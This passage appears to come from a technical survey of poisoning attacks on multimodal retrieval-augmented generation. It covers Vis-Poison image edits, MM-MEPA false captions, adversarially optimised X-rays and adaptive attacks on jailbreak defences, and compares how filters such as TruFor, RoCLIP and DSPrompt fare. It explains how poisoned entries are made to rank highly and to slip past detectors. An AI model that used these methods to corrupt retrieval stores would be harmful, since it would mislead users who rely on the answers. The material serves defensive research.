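Experiments on retrieval point the same way, though there are fewer of them. Zhang, Suya and colleagues optimised hubs to withstand JPEG compression and blurring, which are essentially squeezers. An image that stays near the queries after such changes should also produce a low squeezing score, although the researchers didn't run a detector. Defences for language models have done no better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks beat twelve defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. Success rates were above 90% for most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

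Evading a detector puts an additional constraint on an attacker, which can make the poisoned image less effective or the change more visible. Even a detector that can be evaded therefore has some value. Ha and colleagues' detectors provide almost none of this benefit, because they barely detected attacks that made no attempt to evade them.

### RoCLIP, IRAG and DSPrompt

Few published evaluations of defences for multimodal RAG include the filters described so far. DSPrompt, which adds learned vectors to a frozen encoder, is compared in its paper only with RoCLIP and an undefended system. RoCLIP was designed to make CLIP training robust to poisoned data. When applied at query time, it re-matches each retrieved image with the most similar stored text, which may separate a poisoned image from the attacker's misleading text.

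The table gives results for three of the four test sets. The first two use PoisonedEye's attack on a whole class of pictures, and WebQA uses the globalised attack with five entries.

| Test set | Poison in top three: no defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt | Attack success: no defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 88.1% | 29.3% | 7.0% | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 67.0% | 5.4% | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% |
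| WebQA | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% |

On WebQA, RoCLIP more than halved attack success, but the poison still reached the top three results for 83% of queries. Swapping the text would explain this, because the image stays in the results while the attacker's wording drops out. Still, only 17% of answers matched those the system gave from a clean store, compared with 15% with no defence and 80% with DSPrompt. The globalised attack aims to ruin answers, so judging RoCLIP by attack success alone makes it look much better than it was.

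PoisonedEye includes a version of its attack designed to get past RoCLIP. This version optimises the poisoned image to resemble its own text as well as match the query, so that re-matching returns the attacker's text. PoisonedEye reports that RoCLIP lowered this version's success by only 38.11%. Liu, Lai and colleagues used the same version for the Places365 and ImageNet rows, where RoCLIP reduced attack success by 68% and 48%, respectively. RoCLIP still stopped a fair share of these attacks, though fewer than its designers would want.

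DSPrompt has not had an equivalent test. It was trained against a simulated attacker that takes 20 optimisation steps per image. For the final evaluation, Liu, Lai and colleagues used poisoned samples made with each attack's original procedure. Some of those attacks are stronger than the training attacker, with up to 500 steps, but the paper reports no attack optimised against the finished encoder. The 6.7% and 0.6% are therefore results against attackers who don't know about DSPrompt. An attacker with a copy of the new encoder could run the same optimisation on it, and it is not known whether the training would still protect against the attack.

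The clean-label result is also based on little data. The test had 50 target questions, so the 18% poison retrieval rate corresponds to 9 questions, and the rate's 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 31%.

DSPrompt doesn't flag entries, so it has no detection or false positive rate to compare with those of feature squeezing. Its results on Places365 show why a simple cut-off on similarity to the query would fail. Under the original encoder, average similarity to the queries was 0.68 for poisoned entries and 0.67 for clean ones. Under the altered encoder, it was 0.53 for poisoned entries and 0.64 for clean ones. An average query took 6.7 seconds with DSPrompt, compared with 3.6 with no defense and 11.1 with RoCLIP.

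IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented at the ACM Web Conference, filters the retrieved entries. Liu, Lai and colleagues describe it as combining checks on the images, checks on how well each image matches its text, and a step that separates harmful references from sound ones. They didn't test it against DSPrompt, and they object that it depends on several redundant references for each query. That would be a problem in a store with only one genuine entry on a subject, and an attacker could supply the redundancy through mass injection.

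## Generated and locally edited images that look normal: Vis-Poison

Feature squeezing and DSPrompt target pictures whose pixels an attacker has optimised, but the attack in *Vis-Poison* uses no optimised noise and no text. The attacker takes a real photograph related to a question, has an image-editing model change one detail so that the picture supports a false answer, and publishes the result. One test question asks about the colour of the downspouts on a pub in Chester, England, which are red in the original photograph and black in the edited one. In another case, the edited version of Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul shows him holding a sword instead of a book.

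The attack works because retrieval and answering depend on different parts of the picture. If a system searches by machine-written captions, the caption will probably describe the pub and leave out the downspouts. An embedding of the whole picture also reflects mainly the building. Only the user's question directs the answering model to the altered detail. The researchers compared 180 edited pictures with their originals. The image embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in 98.9% of pairs, and the caption embeddings did in 88.3%.

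### How often the edited pictures worked

The questions came from WebQA, a benchmark of questions about web images. The researchers kept 6,046 questions that a single picture can answer. For 4,416 of them, one editing attempt produced a picture that a checking model accepted as evidence for the false answer. From these they drew 1,260 test cases, 140 for each of nine kinds of edit, such as changing a colour, a count or a sign. Two models had both answered half of these questions correctly without any picture, and had both got the other half wrong.

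They then added the edited pictures to stores of up to 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. The system retrieved one picture per question and passed only that picture to the answering model. The table shows how often the system retrieved the poisoned picture, with ranges across nine captioning models and three image encoders.

| Search method | Store | ASR-R, 1,000 photographs | ASR-R, 30,000 photographs |
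|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written captions | COCO | 81.1–92.8% | 57.2–79.8% |
| Machine-written captions | Flickr30k | 91.4–97.9% | 67.0–88.0% |
| Image embeddings | COCO | 88.7–94.6% | 66.8–84.1% |
| Image embeddings | Flickr30k | 91.0–96.9% | 70.9–87.7% |

In the largest stores, the whole attack succeeded 40.16% to 65.40% of the time, depending on the store, the search method and which of six models answered. Once a model had the poisoned picture, it gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. Colour changes worked best, at 86.9%, and changes to objects' positions worked worst, at 53.9%.

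Prior knowledge gave limited protection. Even on questions that a model had answered correctly without a picture, the edited picture led it to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases. This is a problem for defences such as TrustRAG's second stage, which relies on what the model already knows. However, the prompt told the models to answer "based on the retrieved image". They might have done better with a prompt like TrustRAG's, which asks the model to look for conflicts.

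The success rates favour the attacker because they leave out the 27% of edits that failed the check, although a real attacker could try those again. GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer in 60.0% of cases on a separate sample of 180 unchecked edits, compared with 73.9% for the edits that passed.

The choice of stores probably matters more. COCO and Flickr30k show everyday scenes, and the researchers describe no step that added the original WebQA photographs to them. The edited picture of the pub may therefore have been the store's only picture of that pub. If the original were also there, the two would score almost equally against the question, and the edited one might rank first only about half the time.

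The same problem affects the test with three retrieved pictures, in which the attacker's success fell only slightly. The two extra pictures came from COCO and could rarely contradict the poisoned one. A store with several genuine photographs of each subject could give the model much better evidence, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why TruFor missed the edits

The researchers also ran TruFor, an image-forensics tool, on 180 of the poisoned images. TruFor gives more suspicious images higher scores, and its default threshold is 0.5. The mean score was 0.1087, and the tool blocked 7 of the 180 images (3.89%).

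TruFor looks for a region whose invisible traces don't match the rest of the photograph. Every camera leaves such traces through its sensor and internal processing, and so does later editing. JPEG compression, for example, leaves a grid of 8 by 8 pixel blocks. An object pasted from another photograph brings its own grid, which usually doesn't line up with the one around it.

Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, trained a network to bring out these traces using 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models. They cut the photographs into patches of 64 by 64 pixels after putting them through various combinations of resizing, compression and brightness changes. The network turns each patch into a noise pattern, and training minimises

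$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\in N_i}e^{-s(i,j)}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-s(i,j)}}$$

where $s(i,j)$ is the squared distance between the noise patterns of patches $i$ and $j$. The set $N_i$ contains the patches that share patch $i$'s camera model, position in the frame and editing history. The loss is small when patches in the same set have similar patterns and all other patches have different ones.

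A second network reads the noise pattern together with the picture itself and produces two maps. The anomaly map gives each pixel $i$ a value $a_i$ for how badly it fits the rest, and the confidence map gives it a weight $c_i$ for how far to trust that value. TruFor summarises the maps with statistics such as the weighted average

$$a_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i c_i\, a_i$$

where the weights add up to 1. A small classifier turns these statistics into one score for the picture. The confidence map is there to reduce false alarms, since genuine photographs also contain odd-looking regions. Guillaro and colleagues make the base-rate point themselves.

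TruFor performed well on conventional forgeries, and its average AUROC across seven test sets was 0.857. The AUROC was 0.752 on pictures in which a diffusion model had replaced one object. Many upload sites resize and recompress images, which also weakens the traces of editing. On a set of edited web pictures, resizing followed by recompression lowered the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.740.

Edits by generative models can remove the mismatch altogether. An editing model usually regenerates every pixel, including those in parts that look unchanged, so the whole picture carries the generator's traces. A careful user can then paste only the edited region back into the original photograph, which is called splicing. The spliced picture contains two sets of traces with a boundary between them.

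*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on about 272,000 edited pictures, using F1 to score how well each tool marked the edited pixels. TruFor averaged 0.75 on spliced pictures and 0.14 on fully regenerated ones. On pictures regenerated by the FLUX.1 family of models, its scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.33. These scores measure how well TruFor locates an edit, while the *Vis-Poison* test used its result for the whole picture, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

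The poisoned images came from FLUX.2 [klein], a later model in the same family, and were probably fully regenerated, since the researchers describe no step that pasted the edited region back. TruFor's designers, Guillaro and colleagues, had already listed fully generated images as something it cannot detect, so the low blocking rate is close to what they would have predicted.

The 3.89% figure is also hard to interpret because the paper reports no scores for genuine pictures. If TruFor flags about 4% of clean web photographs at the same threshold, its flags don't help distinguish these poisoned images from clean ones. If it flags almost none, a lower threshold might catch more of the poisoned images. Running TruFor on the 180 originals would have shown how often it flags clean images.

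Synthetic-image detectors, which judge whether a generative model produced the whole picture, would have been the more natural choice here. According to Mareen and colleagues, they can recognise fully regenerated pictures, though they do worse on FLUX.1, and enlarging a picture with a generative model weakens the traces they look for. They also flag genuine photographs that were merely enhanced with a generative model, so a shop that sharpens its product pictures this way could have most of its own catalogue flagged.

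Mareen and colleagues also retrained TruFor to find edits in regenerated pictures, which raised its average F1 from 0.14 to 0.78. But the tools they retrained on one generator's edits did poorly on edits from other generators. An operator would have to keep retraining as new editing models appear.

Checking captions caught more poisoned images than TruFor did. GPT-5.4 captioned each image, then a detector for manipulative prompts and a fact-checker with web access checked the captions. This blocked 41 of the 180 images (22.78%). The fact-checker can catch an altered detail only if the caption mentions it, and captions often don't. The paper again doesn't report how many clean captions were blocked.

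### What the other filters would see

Nobody appears to have tested the other filters in this reference on these images, so the rest of this subsection is inferred from how the filters work.

An exact hash would find no match, since editing changes the file. A perceptual hash might, because the edited picture is a near-duplicate of its source. Hashes such as pHash reduce a picture to a small greyscale version in which a repainted downspout hardly shows. In the tests described earlier, a corner watermark changed about 8 of pHash's 64 bits on average, within the usual threshold of 10. Many local edits should change no more bits than that. Recolouring, the attacker's most effective kind of edit, may alter the fewest bits because the hash keeps only brightness. Replacing a large object or the whole background would alter more.

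This alarm works only if the store contains the clean source image. In the published test it apparently didn't, so a hash would have had nothing to match. A match would be more likely in an encyclopedia-based store if the attacker had edited a photograph from that encyclopedia. But the attacker can take the source from anywhere, and one who suspects a hash filter could start from a photograph that the store is unlikely to hold.

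Even a correct match wouldn't show which version is false, and keeping the older entry helps only if the original arrived first. An operator could instead align the two pictures and find where they differ most. A reviewer who saw the black downspouts beside the red ones would quickly notice the change. The method would also flag every legitimately retouched or recoloured photograph, such as the red and blue versions of one shirt.

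Embedding tests have less evidence for detecting these images. One poisoned picture per question doesn't form a cluster. Its embedding is close to that of its source, but similarities above 0.8 are common in large collections, and a rule that treated such pairs as duplicates would have deleted about 70% of LAION-440M in the SemDeDup experiments. The poisoned picture shouldn't be a density outlier either, or at least no more of one than a genuine picture of the same subject. In a COCO store, a photograph of an old coin might look isolated because COCO has few coins.

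Vector length does not help detect the poisoned picture, because nothing in the attack makes the embedding longer or shorter. Its retrieval count should also look normal, since the picture is made for one question. Feature squeezing would not expose it, because it contains no fragile noise to remove. Blurring might erase the altered detail, but the embedding hardly depends on that detail. Checking that the image and caption agree would not catch it either, because the system writes the caption from the poisoned picture.

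### MM-MEPA: genuine images with false captions

An attacker can also leave the picture alone. In MM-MEPA, an attack that Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, describe, the attacker changes only the text stored with an image, such as its caption, tags or alternative text. This suits sites that control their pictures but let users or staff edit descriptions. The system they attack ranks an entry with image $I$ and text $t$ by a weighted sum:

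$$\text{score}(q,I,t) = \alpha\, e_q\cdot e_I + (1-\alpha)\, e_q\cdot e_t$$

Here $e_q$, $e_I$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the query, image and text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the image. The attacker can't change $e_I$, so the attack looks for a false text whose embedding is close to $e_q$. It also requires $e_I\cdot e_t \ge \tau$, so the text must match the image to at least a chosen threshold $\tau$. This condition makes MM-MEPA an adaptive attack against checks on image-text agreement.

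Edemacu and Shokri tested Vis-Poison on 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, with four retrievers and two answering models. On WebQA, where the system retrieved two entries, CLIP returned the poisoned caption for 89.1% of questions. The attack then succeeded in 52.4% or 64.5% of cases, depending on the answering model. The highest success rate, 91.6%, was on MultimodalQA with the SigLIP retriever. Before the attack, SigLIP had found the right picture for only 15.2% of those questions, so there was little working retrieval to disrupt.

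Some success rates look too high. On MultimodalQA with CLIP, the system retrieved the poisoned caption for 40.4% of questions, but the reported attack success rate with BLIP-2, one of the answering models, was 50.0%. Edemacu and Shokri count a success when the model's answer appears word for word in the poisoned caption, which can happen by coincidence even if the model never received the caption. Unless the two rates cover different sets of questions, some of the successes must be coincidences.

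Comparing captions with pictures did not separate clean captions from poisoned ones, because their similarity scores overlapped heavily for every retriever, as the attack's second condition is meant to ensure. The overlap matters because most of the few existing retrieval-stage defences for multimodal RAG rely on image-text consistency, as Liu and colleagues note in their work on DSPrompt. Paraphrasing the user's question changed the attack's success rates only slightly.

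Every filter that examines only pictures would score these entries as clean because the pictures are genuine. Exact hashing may be an exception. In the experiment, the attacker added captions to the store alongside the true ones and left the images unchanged, so each targeted picture should appear twice with different captions, and a hash would reveal the repeat. But web stores also contain many legitimate duplicates, and an attacker who rewrites an existing caption leaves no second copy. In that case, a record of who changed the caption and when would be more useful than any statistic computed from the image.

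### Are perturbed images easy to catch?

Edemacu and Shokri present their attack as stealthier than MM-PoisonRAG. They argue that heavy changes to an image's pixels can degrade its quality and make it easy for image-forensic classifiers to detect. They offer no measurement or citation for this, and the published evidence gives it little support.

The feature-squeezing and perplexity tests described earlier barely separated MM-PoisonRAG's attacks from clean cases, but neither is a forensic classifier. Nobody appears to have run a forensic tool on the images from those attacks. The TruFor result doesn't show how well one would work on them, because it concerns edited pictures without optimised noise.

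The claim is most plausible for the image that MM-PoisonRAG optimises from random noise to match every question. This image has no camera traces and doesn't look like a photograph, so even a simple classifier or a person glancing at it might recognise it.

The other versions look harder to detect. One of the attacks that target a single question uses a generated picture with no added noise, so there is no perturbation to find. Another adjusts a picture's pixels within limits. TruFor compares parts of a picture with each other, so it may find no region that stands out when noise covers the whole picture. A classifier trained specifically on such noise could do better, but earlier results on image classifiers suggest that an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

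### Poisoned X-rays placed among ordinary ones

Small pixel changes can also make an image look more typical. The medical attack described earlier, from *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, moves genuine images towards the centres of groups of similar ones by changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The attacker pairs each image with a report reworded to shift the severity or likely diagnosis while remaining clinically plausible. This is in-distribution poisoning, meaning that the poisoned items statistically resemble the clean ones.

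The researchers tried seven filters on a store of chest X-rays searched with CLIP. The table shows the share of queries that returned at least one poisoned image in the top one, three or five results.

| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Clustering of images | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Clustering of texts | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
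| Perplexity of texts | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Outliers among the retrieved items | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| Removing unusually high similarity scores | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Removing low similarity scores | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

The study concludes that retrieval of the poison stayed largely unchanged. That is fair for most rows, but the consistency check cut the top-five figure by 18 percentage points, about a quarter. The drop may be because the attack moves the image's embedding and rewrites its report without requiring the two to agree. MM-MEPA does require them to agree, and its captions blended in with the clean ones. The medical attack might lose less to the check if it did the same.

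Removing the highest-scoring results lowered the top-one figure most, from 32.6% to 25.2%. But a search is supposed to find images that match the query unusually well, so this filter probably discards good evidence along with the poisoned images. The study doesn't measure that loss.

People also struggled with the reworded reports. Two doctoral students in medicine searched pools of 200 reports for poisoned ones. Their average F1 was 0.486 when a pool had 20 poisoned reports and 0.087 when it had 2. A reader who flagged 21 reports and found one of the two would score 0.087. The drop is partly due to the base-rate problem again, since a few mistaken flags lower F1 more when there are fewer poisoned reports.

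The attack did moderate damage to answers. When the system retrieved one entry per query, performance fell by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean store, across five answering models and several medical tasks. Adding more poison would increase the damage. When poison made up 8% of the store, retrieval success approached 100%, though an operator should find it easier to notice so many uploads from one source.

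Counting how often each image is retrieved looks more promising than any of the seven filters, though the researchers didn't try it. They injected 40 poisoned images, less than 1% of the store, so the store held more than 4,000 images. Those 40 ranked first for 32.6% of queries, more than 32 times their proportional share. In one example from the study, optimisation raised the share of queries that returned a particular poisoned image in the top five from 0.01% to 5%, which is at least 40 times the average for a store of that size.

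The count might not give a usable alarm, because chest X-rays resemble each other so closely that a few typical clean ones could be natural hubs that also come up for many patients. To check, the operator would need to run a set of past scans through the store and compare the counts. An attacker could lower each image's count by spreading the same effect over more images, but would then have to upload more of them.
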